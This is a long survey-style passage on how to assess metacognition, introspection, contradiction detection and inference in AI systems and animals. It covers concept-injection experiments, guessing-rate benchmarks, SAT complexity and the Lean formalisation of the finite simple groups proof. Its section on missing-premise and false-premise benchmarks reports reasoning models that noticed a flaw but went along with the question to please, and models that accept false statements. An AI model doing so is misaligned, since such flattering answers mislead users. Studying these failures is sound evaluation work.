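A system can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. If B replaced its 90% with 99% and its 30% with 80%, its discrimination would stay at 0.81, because only the order of the confidences matters, but its calibration error would rise to about 23 points. Anyone who knew B's record could correct this by relabelling the two levels. The same fix would not work for A, whose confidence does not distinguish one answer from another.

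### Correcting for accuracy

The comparison between A and B was fair because they were equally accurate. If the questions are easier for one system, its discrimination score will usually be higher even when its monitoring is no better.

Signal-detection theory, which began as a way to analyse how well people detect faint signals, shows why. Suppose an observer has to decide whether a patch of dots is drifting left or right. On each trial, the observer receives one noisy piece of evidence and answers "right" if it is positive and "left" if it is negative. d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence for the two directions, measured in standard deviations of the noise. An ideal observer is more confident the further the evidence lies from zero. With d′ = 1, this observer answers correctly 69% of the time and has a discrimination score of 0.66. With d′ = 2, accuracy rises to 84%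 and the score to 0.80. The observer uses the evidence perfectly in both cases, so the score is higher in the second only because the dots are clearer.

In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction for task performance. Their measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the real observer's confidence ratings. The assessor divides it by the real observer's d′. An ideal observer gets a ratio of 1, and a ratio of 0.5 means that confidence reflects much less evidence than the answers do. The ratio can exceed 1 if an observer gets more evidence after answering, as people do when they realise a moment later that they pressed the wrong key. The method assumes a choice between two options and a particular shape for the noise, so it is hard to apply to a chatbot answering open questions. An assessor can still compare systems on questions they find equally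 hard.

### Animals that decline a test

Animals cannot say how confident they are, but researchers can let them decline to answer. In the 1990s, J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to give one response to a high tone and another to any lower tone. The dolphin could also give a third response, which replaced the trial with an easy one. It used this option mostly for tones close to the boundary, where it made most of its mistakes.

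In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001), Robert Hampton tested whether monkeys can judge their own memory. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a test of finding that picture among others. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining the test earned a less attractive pellet. On some trials the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys did better on tests they chose than on tests they were forced to take, which would not happen if they declined at random. They had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so they could not be reacting to a difficult display. On a few trials Hampton left out the first picture, and the monkeys usually declined the test.

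Peter Carruthers objected in *Meta-cognition in Animals* (2008) that none of this requires an animal to represent its own mind. On his account, a tone near the boundary gives the dolphin a weak belief that the tone is high and an equally weak belief that it is low. Neither belief makes the matching response very attractive, so the dolphin chooses the safe option. It needs beliefs about the tone that vary in strength, but no beliefs about those beliefs. Similarly, a strong memory of the picture could lead the monkey to choose the test without first judging that it remembers.

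In a 2008 study, Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to sort mixtures of two smells and recorded neurons in the front of the brain while the rats waited to learn whether they had been right. The firing differed between right and wrong choices about the same mixture, so it did not simply reflect how difficult the mixture was. The rats were also more likely to give up waiting after choices that were probably wrong. A state like this carries information about the rat's own decision, apparently guides its behaviour, and can be wrong, so it seems to meet the three conditions for a representation. Carruthers could still say, correctly, that it is much simpler than a thought about one's own thinking. This difference matters if an assessor wants to rely on what a system reports about itself, but not if the assessor only wants to know whether the system will hold back when it is likely to err.

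Opt-out tests suit language models too, because the numbers they state may have little to do with what they do. zxsimon points out that even a well-calibrated model might ignore its stated confidence when it acts, and suggests making it bet. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns nothing, answering pays on average only if the probability p of being right satisfies

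p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. By varying the penalty, the assessor can infer the confidence the model acts on, provided the model is risk-neutral and trying to maximise its average score.

### What a model could know only from the inside

The best-known early work on language models is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had models write an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. These estimates were better when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the same question. The researchers then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability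 partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated. The predicted probabilities rose when the researchers supplied a document that contained the answer.

A model could make many of these predictions without monitoring anything, since almost anyone would guess that a chatbot is more likely to know the capital of France than the name of a village's mayor in 1953. Philosophers use "privileged access" to mean a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which the hungry person knows directly but others have to infer from that person's face or words.

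Researchers disagree about whether introspection in a machine must be more reliable than what an outsider could learn about it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) uses a lighter definition without this requirement. It reports that a model could work out its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, after writing a sentence. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Song and colleagues found in a reply that a model asked for a "factual" sentence generally reported a low temperature. It seems to have guessed from the request, as an outsider could. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter definition, which requires a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. This seems the better standard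 for an assessor, who gains nothing from a report that an outsider could match with little computation.

Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that the first model might simply have run through each situation and seen what it would do, as a person can predict their answer to a sum by doing the sum. When Song and colleagues tested models' judgments about grammar, a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, though *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have it for their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond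 in particular ways.

### Planting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first published by Anthropic in 2025, that test whether a model can detect a change to its internal state. The researchers changed the model's activations but not its text, so it could not find the answer by reading. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, they recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. They then told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Nanda and colleagues had used a similar kind of addition to flip discs in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, but nobody had asked that model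 whether it detected the change.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the injected concept correctly and reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own output. The false-alarm rate matters as much as the success rate, because a model that always reported an injection would never miss one. Opus 4.1 reported no injections in 100 trials without one. A true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result, but 3% is well below 20%.

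The model often failed in strange ways. After an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. With "amphitheaters", it began to deny an injection, accidentally used the word, and then reversed its answer. Stronger injections could make it talk only about the concept or produce garbled text.

Lindsey lists four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence must be internal and not run through the model's earlier output, and the model must represent the fact that it is in that state. A model would fail the fourth criterion if stimulation made it say "love" when asked what it was thinking about, without first registering anything about itself. Stimulation alone is less likely to produce a correct answer to a yes-or-no question about unexpected thoughts. Lindsey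 regards success on such a question as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, but says the experiments do not demonstrate it directly.

Another experiment is closer to everyday error monitoring. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually treated the word as an accident. When they also inserted the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on a trace of what it was about to say, not only on whether the word fits the conversation.

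### Noticing something, but what?

Adding a large pattern to a network's activations could simply make it more likely to answer yes. Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large open models with 821 concepts and questions more like the original one. In 29% of its coherent replies at one setting, an injected Qwen model reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At other layers, it clearly reported injections in itself more often than it made any of these false claims, so a bias towards yes explains part of the effect but apparently not all of it.

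Lederman and Mahowald also found that the models often detected an injection without identifying the concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model had a vague sense of the concept, a wrong guess after an injection of "bread" should be something like "flour". When they made the model say the concept word before the question, correct naming improved much more than detection did. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and finds a name for it by other means. They compare this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's classic argument that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

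In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something about this is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they altered only the prompt, for example by telling the model it was obsessed with a concept and had to relate everything to it. Two open models that had passed the original test often classed these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance, and Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

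This is strong evidence that the two models cannot tell where the oddity came from. It is weaker evidence against monitoring, because a system could notice its own state without knowing the cause, as people do with headaches. Singh and colleagues concede this, but they have a deeper objection that resembles Carruthers's. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations grew too large would detect injections reliably without monitoring its own thinking. They think that settling the matter requires evidence about a model's internal organisation as well as its behaviour.

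Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since collected some of that evidence in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They found that detection runs in two stages. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to many different planted patterns and suppress later features that otherwise produce the answer "no". For some pairs of concepts, adding either the difference between them or its exact opposite triggered a report, so detection did not depend on a single "yes" direction in the activations. The table compares their results for Gemma3-27B with the earlier ones. For Lederman and Mahowald's models, it gives the highest rate at any layer, so the two hit rates may come from different layers.

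| Study | Model | Noticed the injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B, refusals removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

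The last row comes from a version of Gemma after researchers removed the direction responsible for refusing requests. Training apparently teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides part of what they can detect. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a Qwen model that nearly always denied an injection, although its inner layers showed clear signs of one. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With nine possible concepts, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the right one, roughly as much as narrowing nine candidates down to four or five. This counts against the suggestion in the LessWrong post *Introspection or entropy?* that injections just make a model uncertain. It also suggests,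 contrary to Lederman and Mahowald's account, that the model had some access to the content of the injection.

A harder task avoids yes-bias by asking where the injection was. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, planted a concept at one of ten marked words or nowhere. Three smaller models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Random patterns of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were not merely reacting to a large disturbance. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, however, the Llama model falsely reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none. Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two small groups of components, one affecting whether the model reports anything and the other which position it picks. They hold that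 detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the report depends on the inner change and does not merely translate it into words.

However, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show that the location of an injection is easy to find. They planted patterns in one of nine sentences and trained a simple probe to identify which one from the activations at the end of the prompt. Before any training, when the model's weights were random, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Early in training, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model was still at chance. By the end of its basic training, the model had reached 90%. A model that reports the location may therefore be reading an obvious trace, much as an untrained network passed on traces of the Othello board. Its success is poor evidence that it can report how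 it reached a conclusion or how likely that conclusion is to be right.

An assessor mostly wants to know whether a model tracks its own knowledge and mistakes, which, unlike a planted concept, were not put there from outside. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers a link between the two kinds of monitoring. In models trained to report some of their own internal signals, the components that detect anomalies were also responsible for those reports. The same components might carry information about confidence, but the study used low-level signals that the researchers chose because they were easy to verify.

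### How often models guess

In ordinary use, a failure of monitoring often appears as a confident answer to a question that the model should have declined. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced the AA-Omniscience benchmark to measure this. The current version has 3,000 open questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and a model may decline any of them. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including refusals. It is in effect a guessing rate, since it measures how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining.

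Capable models can differ widely on this measure. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* reported that in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 48%. These figures come from the first version of the benchmark. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, so the figures are only roughly comparable with later results.

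The rate reflects both monitoring and control. If system B answers everything, all 30 of its failures are wrong answers and its rate is 100%. If it declines the 33 questions on which it has 30% confidence, it gets 60 right and 7 wrong, and its rate drops to 7/40, or 17.5%, even though its monitoring is the same. In the benchmark's overall score, a right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and refusals count as zero, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. B should therefore decline the 33 questions, which raises its score from 40 to 53. System A should answer everything, even though this gives it a guessing rate of 100%.

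A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In a later set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 67%. The small model may be excellent at monitoring what it knows, or it may just decline often.

A user also can't judge from the guessing rate how far to trust an answer. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and has a guessing rate of 50%. It answers 15% of the questions wrongly, which is about 18% of the answers it gives. Another model gets 20% right and has a guessing rate of only 20%. It answers 16% of the questions wrongly, but that is 44% of the answers it gives. To measure monitoring separately, an assessor would need to know how the model would have done on the questions it declined. Hampton found this out for his monkeys by sometimes making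 them take the test.

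## Contradiction detection: noticing that things cannot all be true

Contradiction detection is the ability to notice that a set of statements cannot all be true. A system can judge each of its answers sensibly and still contradict itself. Suppose it is 90% confident in each of three statements: a museum opens on Mondays, the museum's café opens whenever the museum does, and the café is shut on Mondays. Each confidence level may be reasonable by itself, but at least one of the statements must be false.

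Logicians call a set of statements inconsistent if no possible situation would make all of them true. Let p stand for "the museum opens on Mondays" and q for "the café opens on Mondays". The three statements are p, "if p then q" and not-q. Since p and q can each be true or false, there are four possible situations.

| Museum | Café | p | if p then q | not-q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | true | true | false |
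| open | shut | true | false | true |
| shut | open | false | true | false |
| shut | shut | false | true | true |

The three statements are never all true in the same row, so the set is inconsistent. Yet every pair is consistent, as with the late train. In the first row, p and "if p then q" are both true; in the second, p and not-q are both true; and in the fourth, "if p then q" and not-q are both true.

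### Where the clash lies

A contract contradicts itself if it gives a deadline as thirty days on page 2 and sixty days on page 40. A reader can notice this from the contract alone, provided they still remember page 2 when they reach page 40.

An invitation to a meeting on "Tuesday, 5 December 2026" contradicts the calendar rather than itself, because that date is a Saturday. A system that accepts the invitation without comment may lack this information, or may have it but fail to apply it. An assessor can find out which by asking separately what day the date falls on.

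A system's own answers can also contradict each other, as when a chatbot tells one user that a bridge opened in 1932 and another that it opened in 1936. The chatbot usually has no record of the first conversation during the second, so it has no opportunity to notice the contradiction. To test whether it can, the assessor has to show it both answers.

### Noticing a contradiction and removing it

Philosophers call the repair of a contradiction belief revision. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known theory in 1985. In their theory, a reasoner who accepts new information gives up enough old beliefs to be consistent again and keeps as many others as possible. In both the museum and train examples, giving up any one of the three statements would restore consistency, so the reasoner also needs some ranking of which beliefs to keep.

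Detecting a contradiction and repairing it can each happen without the other. A database that overwrites a customer's old address with a new one never holds both, and never detects that they differed. A historian may note that two witnesses disagree without trying to resolve the disagreement. Truth maintenance programs, an older kind of AI software, both detected and repaired contradictions by recording which beliefs depended on which.

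In *Criteria of Rationality and the Problem of Logical Sloth*, Kukla (2022) points out that a duty to remove known contradictions gives no grounds for criticising someone who refuses to look for any. A system that never looked would satisfy that duty, so an assessor who scores only how well a system corrects contradictions that others point out won't learn whether it finds them itself.

Detecting a contradiction differs from monitoring, which concerns one's own knowledge. The historian can discover that the witnesses contradict each other without any self-assessment. The two abilities overlap when the clashing statements are one's own beliefs, because noticing the clash is a reason to lower one's confidence in at least one of them. Whether detecting a contradiction already requires inference is a separate question.

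### The cost of checking

A truth table like the one for the museum tests a whole set of beliefs at once. If the whole set could be true together, so could every part of it, so there is no need to test each pair and triple separately. But the table doubles in length with each additional independent simple statement. Two statements need four rows, ten need 1,024, and thirty need more than a billion.

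The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used this to make an argument about minds in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). He imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even running for 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe, it could not finish checking a set of beliefs containing only 138 independent statements. Modern figures for the universe and the proton lower that number only to 136, and a computer a million times faster could check about twenty more statements. People hold far more than 138 beliefs, so no finite mind can check all of them in this way.

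Cherniak (1983) criticised philosophers for idealising memory, citing W. V. Quine's influential model of human belief as an example. Only a small part of what a person believes is active at any moment, so two contradictory beliefs can coexist for years if nothing brings them to mind together. Cherniak later concluded that a rational agent need only remove some of the inconsistencies in its beliefs some of the time, a standard he called minimal rationality.

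A truth table is about the slowest method there is. People can see that a contract gives two deadlines without filling in 1,024 rows. Computer scientists study the best possible methods for a problem called satisfiability, or SAT, which is to decide whether a set of statements built from simple ones with "and", "or" and "not" can all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives a practical example, checking that the requirements for scheduling conference sessions are consistent.

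SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, by putting in the values and seeing whether every statement comes out true, and that a fast method for SAT would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Whether such a method exists is the question of P versus NP, which is still open, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). One example is enough to prove that a set of statements is consistent, but proving it inconsistent means ruling out every case, and nobody knows a fast way to do this that always works.

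Until October 2026, most researchers assumed something stronger than P ≠ NP. They worked with 3-SAT, in which each statement joins three simple statements or their negations with "or". As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the exponential-time hypothesis held that for some fixed c greater than 0, every method for 3-SAT with n simple statements needs time 2^(cn). An OpenAI model refuted this with a method that, for m clauses (the "or" statements), takes time

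(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than cn for any fixed c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found another such method on 16 October with no human input. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported that a simpler refutation existed.

Cherniak's practical point still holds. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method remains an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. So the discovery refutes a general claim about how the computation needed for checking grows, but it doesn't reduce that computation for any mind or machine that could exist.

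Older methods weaken Cherniak's argument much more. Modern SAT programs try a value and follow its consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they record its cause to avoid repeating the mistake, then backtrack. They often solve industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, and Fortnow expects the new kind of algorithm will never beat them in practice. Language models can work similarly. In early 2025, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did far better on 3-SAT puzzles than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its written working resembled a search with backtracking.

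Some kinds of contradiction can also be found quickly, even among many beliefs. If every statement joins at most two simple ones, as "if p then q" does, known methods take time roughly in proportion to the length of the list. So on Cherniak's argument, a system can be excused for missing some contradictions, but not the one about the museum's café. Dantas (2017) also concludes that for finite reasoners, efficient reasoning is part of being rational, so there is "no rationality through brute-force". If so, an assessor should record both how many contradictions a system finds and how the time it needs grows with the number of statements.

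Checking beliefs for consistency is harder when they use "all" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can decide in every case whether a set of such statements is consistent.

### Whether consistency is always required

Many philosophers think that a rational person who could check everything would have no contradictory beliefs. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022), in *Abstract rationality*, state the common view that rationality requires a person's attitudes to be coherent. Consistency is one of the conditions they define.

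Makinson's preface paradox (1965) is a well-known reason to doubt that inconsistent beliefs are always irrational. An author has researched every claim in a book and believes each one, but knows that books like it always contain mistakes, and so says in the preface that this one surely does too. That seems modest and sensible, but the claims and the preface cannot all be true. If the book makes 300 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the author should be about 95% confident that the book contains an error.

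Some philosophers reply that the author doesn't believe every claim. Hannes Leitgeb, for example, has suggested that someone who publishes a long book is committed only to the view that the great majority of its claims are true. This restores consistency, but a reader who points to the sentence on page 112 and asks whether the author believes it presumably expects the answer yes.

Others, including Henry Kyburg and David Christensen, accept that the author's beliefs are inconsistent and deny that this is irrational. On their view, believing each of many claims does not oblige anyone to believe that all of them are true. What has to fit together is the author's degrees of confidence, and these do. If a set of statements is inconsistent, at least one must be false, so the chances of each being false have to add up to at least 100%:

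(1 − P₁) + (1 − P₂) + … + (1 − Pₙ) ≥ 1.

If a set of statements cannot all be true, their individual chances of being false must add up to at least 100%. The author's 300 claims at 1% each and the preface at 5% add up to 305%, which meets that requirement. The three museum statements at 10% each add up to only 30%, so those confidence levels cannot all be right. Someone equally confident in all three could be at most two-thirds sure of each.

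Defenders of consistency can point out that even the slightest inconsistency in a formal system allows someone to deduce every statement (Charlesworth 2016). For example, p implies "p or the moon is cheese", and adding not-p then implies that the moon is cheese. The author avoids this by refusing to combine all 300 claims into one. Combining a few is still safe, because the uncertainty of a conclusion is never more than the total uncertainty of its premises. If each claim is 99% probable, a conclusion that follows from two of them is at least 98% probable, but one that needs all 300 has no guaranteed minimum probability above zero. This seems the best reply, though it does not help in mathematics, where authors routinely rely on hundreds of earlier results and expect no loss of certainty.

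An assessor should therefore not mark a system down for adding "some of these dates are probably wrong" to a list of 300 dates. The system may have noticed that this statement is inconsistent with the list and be right to keep both.

### An error in a 15,000-page proof

Mathematicians relied on hundreds of earlier results to classify the finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. The classification theorem lists all of these pieces. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles, so contradictions could easily go unnoticed.

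In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that it had rewritten the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. The work exposed many mistakes in the published articles, mostly typing errors, errors in tables or missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. An earlier AI project at Tsinghua University had formalised four theorems on the way to the classification. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that this project also found and resolved conflicting definitions in two classic works, and that its system stopped and called for human judgment when it met something doubtful.

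The worst of Axiom's 34 concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the 1986 proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it by another route. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, the assertion was that a certain operation never leads out of a particular family of groups, and the agents showed that it does for a group called PSL₂(49). Axiom then consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the original project. They worked out a new route from a 1976 theory of Solomon's, and the agents proved the missing result.

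It is hard to say whose ability found the error. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects each step. When it rejects one, the claim may be false, or it may be true but badly argued, and the kernel does not distinguish between the two. Somebody has to find a case like PSL₂(49) to show that the published claim is false, and here the agents seem to have done so. But without the kernel they might have missed the gap, as human readers had for forty years. Humans had also chosen the sources, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows that they had given the agents an initial plan of the proof.

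A kernel also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer accepts as well-formed. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's whole numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. The mistake would come to light because nobody could complete a proof. The post applies the same reasoning to Axiom's theorem, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the agents managed to prove the theorem from them.

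It makes sense to credit the ability to the agents, kernel and staff together, and to test the agents alone before crediting them with it. An assessor could plant false steps in correct proofs and compare how many the agents find with and without Lean. Some recent retractions hint that Lean makes a difference. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, a little under half of them with Lean code. Xena reports that three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

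### Problems that have no answer

Several experiments have tested language models without an outside checker by giving them tasks with a false or missing premise. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered problems from that year's mathematics competitions so that the statement to prove was false, and experts reviewed the altered versions. The best model, GPT-5, still went along with the false statement 29% of the time.

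A model that goes along with a faulty question may have missed the fault, or it may have noticed it and tried to please. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) found signs of the second in *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking*. They removed a necessary piece of information from mathematics questions, like asking for the total price of five apples without giving the price of one. Models trained to reason at length often wrote early in their working that something might be missing, but then went over the question repeatedly instead of saying so. Models without that training gave shorter answers and were better at rejecting the question.

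Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern more widely in *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises and some that lack necessary information. They tested 20 models and found that extra training in reasoning made models worse at declining such questions, by 24% on average. One plausible reason is that this training rewards final answers and uses problems that always have one. The models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The test design is still good, and an assessor can improve it by mixing in the intact versions of the problems, as with the train timetables.

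### Forecasts that do not add up

Contradictions among probabilities are easier to measure because they vary in degree. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that it will rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, a 40% chance that it will not. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%.

A trader could profit from a system that puts the chance of rain at 70% and the chance of dry weather at 40%. The system should be willing to pay 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 40p for one that pays £1 if it stays dry. If it buys both from the trader, it spends £1.10, collects £1 whatever the weather, and loses 10p. If the probabilities added up to only 90%, the trader would instead buy both tickets from the system and again make 10p. Dividing the original probabilities by 1.1 gives 63.6% and 36.4%, which removes the contradiction but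 doesn't show whether the mistake was in the forecast of rain or of dry weather.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. It generates sets of logically related questions, collects a model's forecasts and calculates how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against them. The forecasters that lost less also tended to be more accurate. This is useful because an assessor can check consistency immediately but must wait for the events to check accuracy. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), by some of the same researchers, GPT-4 forecast that a sporting record would be worse in a later year than in an earlier one, which is impossible.

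A forecaster can pass some of these checks without knowing anything. If it answers 50% to every question, its probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 100%, as they should. It also satisfies the rule that P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B), since both sides come to 100%. It fails only when it is also asked how likely B is if A happens. P(A and B) should equal P(A) times the probability of B if A happens, which is 25%, but the forecaster has answered 50%.

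### Clashing answers and long documents

Language models have also contradicted themselves about plain facts. Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question and then, separately, to judge whether that answer was correct. In their example, ChatGPT says that 7 + 8 is 15, then rejects the statement "7 + 8 = 15". GPT-4 agreed with itself only 76% of the time. This figure measures inconsistency rather than failure to detect a contradiction, since the models did not see both answers together.

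Mündler and colleagues (2023) also tested detection, in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*. They had a model write two sentences for the same place in a text and checked whether the sentences contradicted each other. By their count, 17.7% of the sentences that ChatGPT produced involved a contradiction. When they showed ChatGPT both sentences and asked whether the two conflicted, it did fairly well, scoring about 80% on F1, a measure that is lowered by both missed contradictions and false alarms. So ChatGPT could recognise at least some of its own contradictions when it was shown them.

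Contradictions are harder to detect in long documents, because the reader first has to find the two sentences that conflict. *ContraDoc* (2023), by Jierui Li, Vipul Raheja and Dhruv Kumar, contains 449 documents with a contradiction and others without one. GPT-4 did best of the four models they tested and could outperform people, but it was unreliable when spotting the contradiction required some understanding of context.

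Documents without a contradiction matter a great deal in such a test, and even more in actual use. Suppose a system catches 90% of contradictory contracts and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 20 contracts in 1,000 contain a contradiction, it will catch 18 of them and raise 49 false alarms, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings will be wrong. About 95% of its warnings would be right on a test in which half the contracts were contradictory.

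## Inference: reaching a conclusion because it follows

A reader who notices that a contract gives two deadlines knows that at least one is wrong. The reader might then use the date of the final payment to infer which one. To infer is to reach a new conclusion because the information one already represents supports it.

Inferences come in four main kinds. Deduction reaches a conclusion that must be true if the premises are: the café opens whenever the museum does, and the museum is open, so the café is open. Induction extends a pattern to new cases: the café has been shut every Monday this year, so it will be shut next Monday. Abduction infers the explanation that best fits the facts: the café's ceiling is dripping, so a pipe has probably burst. Analogy applies what is true of one case to a similar one: the gallery across the river lets students in free, so the museum may do so too. Only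 deduction guarantees its conclusion. It is also the easiest to mark, so most of the evidence about machines concerns deduction and puzzles with a checkable answer.

### Inference and implication

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguished inference from implication. Implication is a relation between statements that holds whether or not anyone thinks about them, while inference is a change in what someone accepts. Suppose someone believes that the museum opens on Mondays and that the café opens whenever the museum does. These beliefs imply that the café opens on Mondays. But if the person walks past on a Monday and finds the café shut, it is sensible to give up one of the two beliefs rather than conclude that the café opens on Mondays. Every belief also implies endless trivial ones, such as that either the museum opens on Mondays or pigs can fly. A machine that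 spent its time deriving these would make no logical mistakes but would still be bad at inference, because inference also involves selecting which conclusions are worth drawing.

Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, separates an argument, which is a set of propositions, from reasoning, which is a psychological transition from one state, such as a belief, to another. He wants his account to cover unjustified transitions too. A gambler who sees five reds in a row and concludes that black is due has made an inference, though a bad one, and a test that counts only right answers would miss it.

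Wright (2012) points out that people can also infer from something they merely suppose, or even think false. A lawyer may draw out the consequences of a witness's story to discredit it. So an assessor can tell a system to suppose some premises and see what it concludes, without settling whether it believes anything.

### What "because" requires

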